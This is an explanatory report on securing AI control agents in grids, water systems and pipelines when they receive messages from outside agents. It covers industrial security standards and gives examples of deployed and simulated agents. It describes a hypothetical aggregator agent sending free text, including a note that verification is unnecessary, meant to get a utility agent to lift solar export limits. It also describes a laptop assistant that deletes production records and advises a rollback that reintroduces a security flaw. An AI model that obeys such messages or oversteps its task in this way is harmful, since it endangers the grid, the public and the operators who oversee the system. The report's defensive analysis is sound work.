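# Trust boundaries for AI agents in industrial control that receive messages from other agents

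## Industrial control systems, AI agents and trust boundaries

An industrial control system is the equipment and software that runs a physical process, such as filling a reservoir, moving gas along a pipeline or keeping power flow on a grid within limits. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. Companies are now proposing, and in places using, AI agents built on language models to help run OT. A control agent is an agent that recommends actions on OT or can carry them out. Some control agents will receive messages from outside agents, meaning agents that other organisations run or that sit outside the operator's control network. Each message crosses a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted system and needs to be checked. How strict the check must be depends on the equipment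 behind the boundary.

### From sensor to control room

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operator wants, and works out a command. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor) carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes anything from milliseconds to minutes, according to *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

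The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that engineers program with the logic, timers and arithmetic for one process. Operators watch the process on a human-machine interface, a screen that displays readings and lets them change set points.

Utilities add supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) where equipment is spread over a wide area, as with water mains, pipelines and power lines. A SCADA server in a control centre polls the PLCs or similar units at each field site, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, over radio, telephone, cable or satellite links. It shows operators the results and sends new set points back. The field units keep running their own control loops between polls. An AI agent in the control centre would therefore act mostly by changing set points, and the PLC would hold the process to the new value whether or not that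 value was sensible.

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls could not disable it, though NIST notes that some modern products let the two communicate. These systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, but a water utility may not have one for every pump.

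### The Purdue levels

Researchers at Purdue University created the Purdue model in the early 1990s. It sorts this equipment and the office computers above it into six levels by function. The table uses one water pump as an example at each level. The pump lifts water into a tank that supplies a town.

| Level | What sits there | In the water-pump example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | The gauge in the tank and the motor of the pump |
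| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and similar units | The PLC that starts the pump when the tank runs low and stops it when the tank is full |
| 2: Local supervision | Operator screens and alarms for one process | The screen at the pumping station, where an operator can change the level at which the pump starts |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Control rooms and data archives for a site or region | The control room that oversees every pump and tank in the town |
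| 4: Business network | Office workstations and local servers | The computer on which a planner schedules pumping for hours of cheap electricity |
| 5: Enterprise network | Company-wide email, personnel and customer systems | The head office's email and customer records |

The boundary between OT and office IT lies between Levels 3 and 4. Operators once protected it with an air gap, meaning few or no connections across it. Mathezer writes in *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the security training organisation SANS Institute, that the gap rarely exists today because businesses want live data from their plants. Firewalls and buffer networks now separate the two sides, and industrial security standards divide the network further into zones joined by controlled conduits. NIST advises operators to permit traffic only between adjacent levels. The planner's schedule should therefore reach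 the pump through the control room, with no direct path from the planner's computer to the PLC.

Devices at lower levels of the model have more access to the physical process and fewer security features of their own, so they depend on the network around them for protection. Mathezer points out that the model's creators never meant it for security, and some engineers think it is outdated. At an industry conference in 2019, Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of OT with office IT had made the model obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that the network design was "probably dead" but defended the layering, which shows how the pieces are supposed to fit together. Mathezer is closer to Langill, arguing that sorting devices by function still helps people decide where to put a check. That use matters most here because this section traces how a message from an unknown sender could reach a pump.

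The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote joint guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. They place predictive machine learning, such as models that spot a failing bearing, at Levels 0 to 3. They typically place language models at Levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. Letting a language model change a set point would be a large step, because it would move the model from Levels 4 and 5 down into Levels 0 to 3.

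### How operational technology differs from office IT

The plainest difference from office systems is the risk of physical harm. An office system failure usually causes delay, but a wrong command to the pump can overflow the tank or leave the town without water. Failures can also spread from one system to others. NIST describes a scenario in which a grid operator loses a microwave communications link, which takes a large generating unit offline, and the resulting imbalance grows into a blackout that reaches refineries and water treatment works. OT security programmes therefore rank safety first, then availability, integrity (protection of data against improper change) and confidentiality, whereas office security programmes typically start with confidentiality.

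The high priority on availability limits which security measures a plant can use. Restarting a computer is a normal remedy in an office, but it may not be possible in a plant that runs continuously, where engineers often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. A security check also cannot refuse every doubtful request, because it must let operators act in an emergency. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

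Timing narrows the choice further. Many OT systems must always respond within a fixed time, and some devices cannot tolerate even the delay that encryption adds. A slow check, perhaps a telephone call, is possible for a tank that takes hours to drain but not for a protective relay on a power line.

Office equipment lasts three to five years, but OT components commonly serve for 10 to 15, and whole systems can stay in use for more than 20. By then the vendor may have stopped issuing security fixes, and the device may lack the memory or computing power for encryption or even password protection. Many sensors and actuators at Level 0 offer no means of authentication (verifying who sent a message), so an intruder who reaches them can forge or replay their data. Messages therefore need to be checked at higher levels, because if a bad command gets past the control room, there may be nothing further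 down that can recognise it as bad.

### Language models, agents and confused deputies

A language model is a machine-learning model that takes in text and generates text in response. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. For a control agent, the window might hold the operator's standing instructions, recent sensor readings and a new message from another company. Developers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same input can produce different answers. This makes language models awkward to combine with PLCs, because control engineers value predictable behaviour. Language models can also produce plausible falsehoods, and partly for that reason CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

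An AI agent is a language model, or another AI model, inside software that lets it act. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies in four other countries, lists memory, outside data sources, a planning process, tools and privileges among the other parts. A tool is a program or service that the agent can use, for instance to look up a reading, send a message or write a new set point. Privileges are the permissions that come with the tools, and they largely determine how much damage an agent can do. The same model poses a minor risk if it can only read the tank gauge but a serious one if it can switch off the pump. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude controlling a grid.

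Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. It is a recent problem, but the related confused deputy problem is much older than language models and can occur in systems without AI.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept a file of usage statistics in its home directory, so the system's managers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

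The compiler's code was correct, but the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. Banning writes to the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output using only the permission the user had given it.

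ASD's ACSC and its partners give a modern example, also hypothetical. A company uses an agent to handle procurement and, for convenience, grants it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An intruder compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because they record every action under a trusted agent's name.

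A control agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the utility's authority over equipment and takes requests from parties who lack that authority. Prompt injection is one way for an outsider to misuse it, but Hardy's user only supplied a file name. An outside agent could likewise simply request something its owner has no right to, and the request will pass if the only test is whether the control agent has permission to act.

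### A request to lift export limits

The rest of the discussion uses rooftop solar as its example. An export limit is the maximum power that a site may send into the grid, and it does not restrict what the household generates for its own use. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Export limit guidance note* (2024), networks impose these limits to stay secure and to avoid congestion when solar generation peaks. Flexible limits, which change with network conditions, let households export more than a fixed limit would.

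The DER Integration API Technical Working Group's *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025) describes CSIP-AUS, a national protocol that Australia already uses to connect a utility's server to solar equipment over the internet. The server sends its limits either directly to a device at the site or to a company's cloud system, which translates them and passes them on. If contact fails, the site reverts to a preset fallback. The *Utility interconnection handbook* (2025) from Ausgrid, Endeavour Energy, Essential Energy and Evoenergy requires a company to sign an access agreement, pass a communication test and obtain digital certificates before its systems may connect to the live server of any of these four networks.

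In the example, an aggregator is a company that manages many small energy resources, such as rooftop solar systems, as one. The DER Integration API Technical Working Group uses the word only for the cloud platform that relays the messages, while the four networks also use it for the company behind the platform.

Suppose that the utility and an aggregator have both added AI agents. On a bright afternoon, the utility has set tight export limits in a district where the lines are close to capacity. The aggregator's agent sends the utility's control agent a message in ordinary language, asking it to lift the export limits on a group of solar units. It attaches a note saying that verification is unnecessary.

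In the existing arrangement, the utility sends out limits and receives measurements and acknowledgements in a fixed format. Here it receives a request in free text, which includes an opinion about the utility's own procedures. Perhaps an engineer at the aggregator cleared a similar request by telephone that morning and the agent garbled the record. Perhaps an intruder controls the aggregator's agent, or the message never came from the aggregator at all. The text alone is not enough to tell which of these happened, and complying would have much the same result in every case, with many units exporting at once into lines that may not be able to carry the power.

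The Purdue levels protect an inverter less than they protected the pump. An inverter connects solar panels to the grid. It is field equipment, but it is mounted on a house wall and may receive commands through a company's cloud and the household's internet connection. No single firewall between Levels 3 and 4 covers that route. The utility has to answer five questions before any limit changes.

1. May this connection exist? The aggregator's cloud system needs a link to the utility's server. It does not follow that the aggregator's agent needs one to the control agent.
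2. Who sent the message, and what may that sender ask for? Authentication deals with the sender's identity and authorisation with the sender's rights. A genuine aggregator may still have no say over units that belong to another company's customers.
3. What may the message contain? A form with fields for the units and the requested limit would have no place for the note.
4. Will the text steer the model? If the utility accepts free text, the note can end up in the context window beside the operator's own instructions.
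5. Is the action safe? That depends on the state of the lines that afternoon, and an honest request from a verified sender can still overload them.

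## Where AI agents work in grids, water systems and pipelines, and who writes to them

The aggregator's request to lift export limits is hypothetical, but AI agents at a large US grid operator already read text that other companies write. Those agents only advise the people who run the grid. Researchers have built agents that set pumps and valves on their own, but have tested them only in simulation or on recorded data.

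The agents differ in their authority: some advise a person, some act once a person approves, and some act alone.

### Outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's transmission grid and monitors reliability across much of the western United States. Companies send it a request when they want to take a line or generator out of service, usually for maintenance. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment. CAISO now uses an AI system called Genie to help review them. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at Open Access Technology International, which built Genie, so the paper's performance figures come from the seller.

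Genie is a group of agents. One writes a nightly report on the next day's outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages as conditions change. Khuhro reports that the nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, while analysts across several teams spend about 40 hours on each day's outages. These times are not for the same work, since reviewers still examine the evidence and make the decisions.

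Genie reads some free text from outside CAISO. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that during the 2025 pilot, one agent scanned outage requests and any attached free-form notes, interpreted them using CAISO's dictionary of operational keywords, and flagged possible discrepancies for review. The requests come from transmission owners, generation companies and utilities. An AI agent at one of those companies could draft such a note instead of an engineer.

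A misleading note cannot switch off a line by itself. Writing for CAISO during the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan said in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI would only advise and operators would make the final decision. Khuhro describes the live system the same way. But if a note led Genie to miss a conflict between two outages, a reviewer with hundreds of requests to clear might approve both. Khuhro's account comes from a 2026 conference panel, where someone asked how to catch events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the model's output with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. Reviewers can only catch the conflicts Genie misses if they also look at requests it has not flagged.

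### Other tools for grid operators

It is hard to tell how typical CAISO is. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to list every use of AI. The commission said the extent of those uses "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026). The utilities must report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

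The documented uses of AI by New York utilities do not directly control the grid. Con Edison uses AI in customer service and to spot equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation, and National Grid works with a company called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers. In South Carolina, the utility Santee Cooper plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but it declined to tell reporters which ones.

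*Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, summarises a private meeting of about 70 executives and engineers from US and European utilities, system operators and technology companies. They agreed that the near-term opportunity for AI was to help engineers and operators work faster, not to replace them. The report calls for greater caution with AI in operations than with tools such as document search.

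The US government is funding tools that would work more closely with grid operators. Its Genesis Mission, which connects 17 national laboratories to speed up research with AI, includes several grid projects. The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, hopes to make grid decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) lists real-time support for operators among the uses that the mission funds. Brookhaven Lab leads a $14 million project on foundation models for the grid, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. POWER Magazine reports that the department is also developing AI agents to help project developers correct errors in their applications to connect to the grid before they submit them. Grid operators say that 80% to 90% of these applications are deficient.

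Nine of the laboratories, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), are also working on a national AI platform for grid operators. According to PNNL (2026), the developers will train the model on grid control data, records of past failures and stress tests, and operators will then test it. As of February 2026 the platform was still a proposal.

In July, PNNL (2026) announced that it would test decision-support tools with Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre. Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds. Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, argues that people cannot work at that speed without automated help, but he still expects a person to make the decision. No one could approve a response to the fastest events in time, and a language model that takes a second or more to answer would also be too late. Conventional automation would have to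 handle those events, while the agent sorts information for slower decisions.

Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is an adviser of this slower kind. An operator asks for an analysis in plain language. Language models choose the steps and explain the results, and established software does the calculations. One agent fetches weather forecasts to simulate hurricane damage. The laboratory tested GridMind on standard grid models with several language models and reports consistently correct results. A design that PNNL presented on the same panel as CAISO also uses established software for its calculations. Its agents would reach that software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and coordinate through agent-to-agent (A2A) protocols.

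Emerald AI's software comes closest to acting after approval. It passes a utility's request for lower demand to a data centre and works out how to meet it, such as by slowing computing jobs or moving them elsewhere. The utility and the data centre give their approval in advance by agreeing on the largest cut, the minimum notice, and the frequency and duration of cuts. The data centre also sets floors that protect critical work. Utility Dive reports that in a UK test the software cut an AI load by more than a third in under a minute. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility preparing a pilot with Emerald AI, still insists on full control of a breaker that can disconnect the data centre.

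### Water agents that act alone in simulation

Researchers working on water have given agents more authority, which is easier to do when the system doesn't supply a real town. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model should not set pumps directly, because it may propose physically impossible actions or answer too slowly. In this design, the model reads descriptions of local events and can also take in weather reports and human instructions. It turns these into targets, such as a demand level from 0 to 4 for the next few hours. A separate machine-learning optimiser then sets the pumps and valves, and no person approves the settings.

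Wen and colleagues tested the design on a simulated network of 97 nodes. With forecasts six hours ahead, pressure error was 36.8% lower and energy use 71.2% lower than with a similar optimiser that had no language model. The system had a low-pressure violation rate of about 15%, against 3% for the simulator's built-in rules, but those rules produced excess pressure at a rate of 93% and used about 35 times as much energy as the system. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the example event descriptions to match known demand levels, so real notices might be less informative.

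In *From Rule-based to Agentic* (November 2026), Tian, Li and colleagues simulated the drains of a city in eastern China, where sewage and storm water share the same pipes. The city's present rules start a pump when the water in its storage tank reaches a set level. In the new system, one agent reads official weather warnings from a public website and extracts the period, area and intensity of the rain. Another decides which of seven pumps to start early. A final check holds this advice until an hour before the expected rain, then compares it with measured rainfall and water levels. If the conditions fit, the change takes effect without anyone having to approve it; otherwise, the present rules stay in force.

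In simulations of ten storms, the agents reduced the volume of flooding and overflow by 69.1% to 90.6% compared with the present rules. An idealised optimiser, with perfect rain forecasts and complete knowledge of the network, did better in every storm. The gain is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the language model, because the present rules do not use the warnings and Tian and colleagues did not compare the agents with a simple rule that starts the pumps when a warning arrives. They tested reworded prompts, which changed the results to varying degrees, but not false warnings.

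*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, July 2026) is less persuasive. It used recorded data from a water-treatment testbed and added simulated attacks. When a forecasting model predicts that the level in a tank will become critical, a language model proposes three ways to drain it. Software rejects any proposal outside fixed limits, estimates the effect of the others, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted peak. The system is meant to act without human approval. It prevented 5 breaches in 15 trials, while versions with two older forecasting models prevented 4 and 2.

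A breach counts as "prevented" here if a simple subtraction for the drained water brought the predicted level below the threshold, and no water was actually moved. Each version also judged the danger by its own forecast, so the counts are not directly comparable. The version with 4 successes intervened only four times, whereas the new system intervened eight times and failed in three.

| System | Stage in late 2026 | Authority | What reaches it from outside |
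|---|---|---|---|
| Genie at CAISO | Live use | Advises a person | Outage requests and notes from other companies |
| GridMind | Tests on standard grid models | Advises a person | Weather forecasts |
| Emerald AI | Demonstrations at data centres | Acts on a utility's request, within agreed limits | Requests from utilities |
| WaterAdmin | Simulation | Acts alone, through an optimiser | Event descriptions, weather reports and instructions |
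| Drainage agents (Tian and colleagues) | Simulation | Act alone, with fixed rules as a fallback | Public weather warnings |
| Tank control (Gopali and colleagues) | Recorded testbed data | Acts alone, within fixed limits | Sensor readings, which an attacker may have altered |

### Who could write to a control agent

Aggregators are only one group of possible senders. Market operators send prices and dispatch instructions, which specify how much a generator should produce. Neighbouring utilities share readings and warn one another of faults. Contractors send work orders and maintenance notes, and equipment vendors send alerts and advice about updates. Any of them could use an AI agent to write these messages.

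Companies that ship gas tell the pipeline operator in advance how much they want to move, which the industry calls nomination, and neighbouring pipelines confirm the volumes at the points where they connect. The grid and water systems in the table do not show how far pipeline operators have adopted language-model agents. An agent in a pipeline control room would probably receive a similar mix of routine figures in a standard form and unusual requests in ordinary language.

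That mixture explains much of the appeal of language models. Conventional software already handles the routine figures well, so a model is most useful for exceptions, such as the note on an outage request or an email about a sticking valve. These messages also have the fewest limits on what the sender can write.

More of the senders may soon be machines. Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at Dominion Energy, writes in a Utility Dive opinion article that developers are working on agents that manage microgrids (small local grids) through peer-to-peer communication.

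### What machines already send one another

Industrial machines have exchanged messages across company boundaries for decades, using protocols that define in advance what a message can contain. Four common protocols cover many of the links between control centres and rooftop equipment.

| Protocol | Where operators typically use it | What its messages carry |
|---|---|---|
| DNP3 | Between a control centre and field sites such as substations and pumping stations | Numbered readings and on/off states, often with a time and a quality flag, and commands to switch equipment or change a value |
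| OPC UA | Between controllers, operator screens and other plant software from different vendors | Named values with defined types, which software can read, write or monitor, as well as alarms and predefined operations |
| OpenADR | Between a utility and an aggregator, building or large customer | Events with a start time, a duration and a price or demand target, and reports and replies from the customer's side |
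| IEEE 2030.5 | Between a utility's server and solar inverters, batteries or an aggregator's system | Limits and schedules, meter readings, equipment status and acknowledgements |

CSIP-AUS, the Australian protocol in the solar example, is a national profile of IEEE 2030.5. A utility can use it to raise an export limit by sending the new limit and the period it applies to, without a note like the aggregator's.

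Protocols with fixed vocabularies still leave some room for free text. OPC UA values can be strings, some versions of OpenADR let the sender add a comment to an event, and IEEE 2030.5 has a function for sending text messages to customers. Conventional software stores or displays such text without acting on it. If a utility connects a language model to the same feed and passes it every field, the text enters the model's context window along with the numbers. A correctly formatted message can also carry a harmful command, and the protocol's vocabulary does not establish who sent it.

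### AI tools on an engineer's laptop

An AI agent can reach OT even if the utility never chose to install one. Engineers often connect their laptops to SCADA screens, maintenance systems and remote-access portals. If an engineer installs an AI assistant, or approved office software includes one, the assistant can work with the permissions of the engineer's open session. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* calls this "shadow AI access" and illustrates it with two hypothetical cases.

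In one case, an engineer asks an assistant to speed up a laptop, and the assistant deletes production records from a shared drive because they look unused. In the other, a technician loses a remote connection after a software update, and the assistant recommends going back to the earlier version. The technician does so, which restores the connection but also brings back the security flaw that the update had fixed.

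Neither case involves an attacker or another agent, but an outside message could still enter. An assistant looking for a way to restore the connection might read a vendor's email or a support page, and the text there could influence its advice. The firewall between the office and the plant would not help much, because the engineer's connection is legitimate.

Utility Dive reports on a survey by the security firm Netwrix of 2,317 security professionals at 1,889 organisations across 60 industries. About three-quarters of the organisations did not fully oversee what AI tools' accounts did in their systems, although 41% let AI agents use sensitive data and perform vital tasks. Because the survey covered so many industries, the figures for utilities alone may differ.

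### Tracing an action back to a message

An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. This is one person's judgement, but the task is demanding. A conventional log may show only which account changed a set point and when. To connect the change to an outside message, an investigator would need the message, everything else in the model's context window, the model's version, and a record of each tool it used. Running the model again might not show whether the message caused the change, because the model's answers vary.

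For the same reason, it is hard to establish whether a message between agents has ever caused a physical effect at a utility. An investigator who finds only a valid command in the log might attribute the event to operator error. Attackers can also use AI to plan or carry out an intrusion, but such an incident would not show that a message had misled the utility's own agent. New York's inventories should show which AI systems the state's utilities run. The utilities would also have to keep the messages for anyone to find out what those systems have read.

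## What industrial security standards require at the boundary

Industrial security standards mostly address the first of the utility's five questions, which is whether the two agents may connect and what may pass over that connection. Many of these standards predate proposals to use language models in industrial control, but they still determine where the aggregator's message would enter the utility's network and which checks it would undergo there.

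### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 is the main international standard for operational technology (OT) security. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops it with ISA99, a committee of automation engineers. It began in factory automation, and the energy sector later adopted it. Part 3-2 covers how to divide up a plant, and part 3-3 lists technical requirements for the whole control system.

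The owner first sorts the plant's assets into zones, which are groups of assets with the same security needs. The Purdue levels are a useful start, but zones depend on risk, so two pumps at the same level may belong in different zones if only one supplies a hospital.

The owner then defines the conduits, which are the controlled channels between zones. Each zone and conduit gets a risk assessment and a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, and higher levels protect against stronger attackers, up to skilled and motivated ones at level 4.

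The full target is a list of seven numbers, one for each of the standard's foundational requirements, because a plant's operator may care a great deal about forged commands and very little about secrecy. IEC gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), in the order of the table below. The 1 in fourth place means that this zone needs only basic confidentiality, even though it needs strong authentication. The table's last column applies each requirement to the link between the aggregator and the utility.

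| Foundational requirement | What it covers | In the solar example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | Which person, program or device is at the other end | The aggregator's system presents a valid certificate |
| 2. Use control | What an identified user may do | The aggregator can make requests only for its own customers' units |
| 3. System integrity | Unauthorised changes to data or software | An altered message fails its signature check |
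| 4. Data confidentiality | Who can read the data | Encryption hides the households' meter readings |
| 5. Restricted data flow | Which traffic may pass between zones | A firewall blocks everything except the agreed protocol |
| 6. Timely response to events | Recording and reporting of security events | The utility logs each request and each refusal |
| 7. Resource availability | Continued operation under overload or attack | A rate limit stops a flood of requests from delaying the server |

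Old equipment often cannot meet a requirement directly. The standard then allows a compensating countermeasure, such as a gateway that checks signatures for a controller that cannot check them itself.

### Where the two agents belong

The aggregator's agent is clearly outside the utility's trust boundary, because it runs on another company's computers, in a zone that the utility does not own. It remains outside even if the utility makes good security a condition of access, as the four Australian networks do with their certificates and communication tests.

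The control agent is harder to place. If it can change export limits, it has the same security needs as the server that issues them, but if it also reads other companies' prose, it resembles an email server too and fits neither zone well. It is probably best to give the agent its own zone, with one conduit to the aggregator and another to the server that issues the limits. The utility can then check the agent's commands at the second conduit, whatever the agent has read. If the agent instead runs on that server under the server's own account, its commands cross no boundary where the utility could check them.

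Teaching notes from LMU Munich (2026) recommend that a conduit match or exceed the highest target level of the zones it connects. If the limit server's zone has a target of 3 and the agent's zone a target of 2, the conduit between them should meet level 3.

The utility already has one conduit to the aggregator, the CSIP-AUS link that carries limits and measurements in a fixed format. Free text between agents has different security requirements, so it needs its own conduit and risk assessment, even if both conduits use the same cable.

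Part 3-3 requires more of a boundary as the target level rises. From level 2, the control system must be able to refuse all traffic by default and admit only listed exceptions. From level 3, it must also be able to disconnect from everything outside it (island mode) and to block all traffic if the boundary device fails. Blocking must not interfere with a safety instrumented system. Disconnection would cause fairly little disruption in the solar example, because each site falls back to a preset limit when it loses contact.

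Zones suit a fenced plant better than they suit an inverter on a house wall. In December 2025, IEC published a specification for applying the IEC 62443 series to industrial devices that connect to the internet and cloud services. A catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *IEC PAS 62443-1-6:2025* (2025), describes it as interim guidance while a committee revises the main parts of the series.

### Firewalls and one-way gateways

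NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82, is more specific about equipment. Stouffer and colleagues advise operators to limit connections to adjacent levels and to make firewall rules as strict for outbound traffic as for inbound traffic. The guide's catalogue of controls also calls for operators to consider whether each OT system needs a direct connection to a public network. This control applies even to low-risk systems, because such connections have few uses in OT and can do serious harm.

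The guide also recommends monitoring the traffic that gets through. OT traffic is more repetitive than office traffic, so a monitor can learn what is normal and flag the rest. This method would work less well on messages between language-model agents, because two legitimate requests for the same change might be worded very differently.

The 2023 edition, revision 3, is the latest final version. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened work on revision 4 in January and listed AI among the technologies that might get new or expanded guidance, but included no draft text.

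A unidirectional gateway, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction, typically with a light source at one end of a fibre and a receiver at the other. An engineer can misconfigure a firewall's software rules, but a diode has no return path to misconfigure. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of a gateway between Levels 2 and 3, which could protect Level 2 and below from an intrusion at a higher level.

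A one-way gateway that faces outward lets the plant export readings and blocks every outside message from entering through it. If it faced inward, it would keep the plant's data from leaking but would still deliver the aggregator's note unchanged.

The utility could put a one-way gateway between its substation controls and the systems that deal with aggregators. An agent on the outer side could then read the state of the lines but could not operate a breaker through that connection. The utility could not put a one-way gateway on the solar link, because that link has to carry limits out and measurements back.

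### Zero trust in operational technology

Dividing a network into zones does little to stop an intruder who is already inside one. Zero trust security assumes such an intruder exists and checks each request by identity, context and risk, wherever it comes from. CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* in April 2026 with four US government departments and agencies. The document applies zero trust to OT and warns against copying the approach unchanged from office systems.

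The guide still calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT. Data should mostly flow outward, with few inbound connections, and each zone should be able to keep running without outside networks. Within a zone, operators can set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. A control agent could, for example, be allowed to read the load on every line but write only the export limits of certain units.

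CISA also advises against connecting the login systems of OT and office IT, so that a stolen office password does not give access to OT systems. Remote users should connect through a single hardened computer, called a jump host, that requires more than one proof of identity. Operators must keep a documented way to bypass these controls in an emergency.

Most OT networks have neither authentication nor encryption. The guide generally prioritizes signing over encryption. A signature shows who sent a command and whether anyone changed it, and if a certificate expires, the equipment can still read an unencrypted message and keep working. Encryption is still necessary for data that enters or leaves the control network, especially over a third party's lines, so the solar link would need both signing and encryption.

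The guide describes two monitoring methods. Baseline detection flags departures from past behaviour, while specification-based detection flags anything outside a defined range of valid behaviour, much as a simple safety system does. Specification-based detection could catch an unsafe export limit even if the request came from a verified sender. But someone has to write the specification, and CISA notes that predicting how a command will affect the process takes a sophisticated understanding of the system. The guide has no section on AI agents, so a utility would have to work out how these rules apply to one.

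### What nine agencies advise about AI

The most direct official advice on AI in control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies describe language models as typically used at Purdue Levels 4 and 5, but do not forbid using them at other levels. The only AI they describe at Level 1 is a small, pre-trained predictive model that runs on a controller for a narrow task, such as spotting an anomaly. At Level 3, they accept AI that recommends actions to operators.

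The data-flow advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC follows from that placement. They prefer designs in which OT pushes the necessary data to the AI system without giving it standing access to the OT network. If data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and staging areas that the operator audits. They also recommend routing any new connection through the plant's existing buffer network or jump host. The aim is to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route into OT for an attacker.

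This design would suit a control agent that only advises. The agent could study exported readings in the office network and tell an operator that a district has room for more solar exports. The operator would then enter the new limit. An agent that sets limits on its own needs a path back into the system that issues them, which is the kind of access the agencies want operators to avoid.

The guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, for safety reasons and because AI may respond too slowly, but it does not ban automatic control. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest that safety thresholds or readings from a separate sensor should trigger human review. Operators should also be able to switch off AI features and return to conventional automation or manual control.

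The agencies warn most firmly against letting language models make safety decisions. Because they define safety as physical safety, the utility in the solar example could argue that an export limit is an ordinary operating decision and that the protective equipment on the line handles safety. That argument is weak on a bright afternoon when the lines are close to capacity, because the limit keeps the protective equipment from having to act.

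The guidance recommends that operators log an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, which would help an investigator trace a changed limit back to a message. The guidance also lists prompt injection as a risk and refers operators to its general advice on secure development, integration and testing. The agencies acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly address office IT. Later guidance on AI agents, from May 2026, covers in more detail how an agent should prove its identity.

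### Which rules are law

Most of the detailed advice about AI is voluntary, and the binding rules are mostly about networks in general.

| Text | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary standard | Companies that accept it in a contract or whose regulator adopts it |
| NIST SP 800-82 | Advice | No utility, unless another rule or a contract adopts it |
| NERC CIP-005 and CIP-012 | Law in the United States | Operators of the high-voltage grid and large generators |
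| Pipeline security directives | Binding US orders | Operators of pipelines that the government has designated as critical |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act | US law | Community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people |
| NIS2 | EU directive, binding through national laws | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors |
| AI Act | EU law | Providers and users of AI systems in the categories it regulates |
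| The December 2025 and April 2026 guidance | Advice | No one |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. CIP-005 requires an operator to draw an electronic security perimeter around the networked systems that the standard covers. Outside traffic may enter only through identified access points. The operator must record a reason for each access permission and deny all other access. People who connect remotely must go through an intermediate system and use multi-factor authentication. These remote-access requirements would probably not apply to an outside agent, because NERC's definition of interactive remote access excludes traffic between systems.

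CIP-012 covers the data that control centres send one another to monitor and assess the grid in real time. Operators must protect this data from disclosure and alteration in transit. The standard exempts speech, but separate rules cover spoken operating instructions. Operators could comply with CIP-012 while sending a bad request, as long as they protected it in transit.

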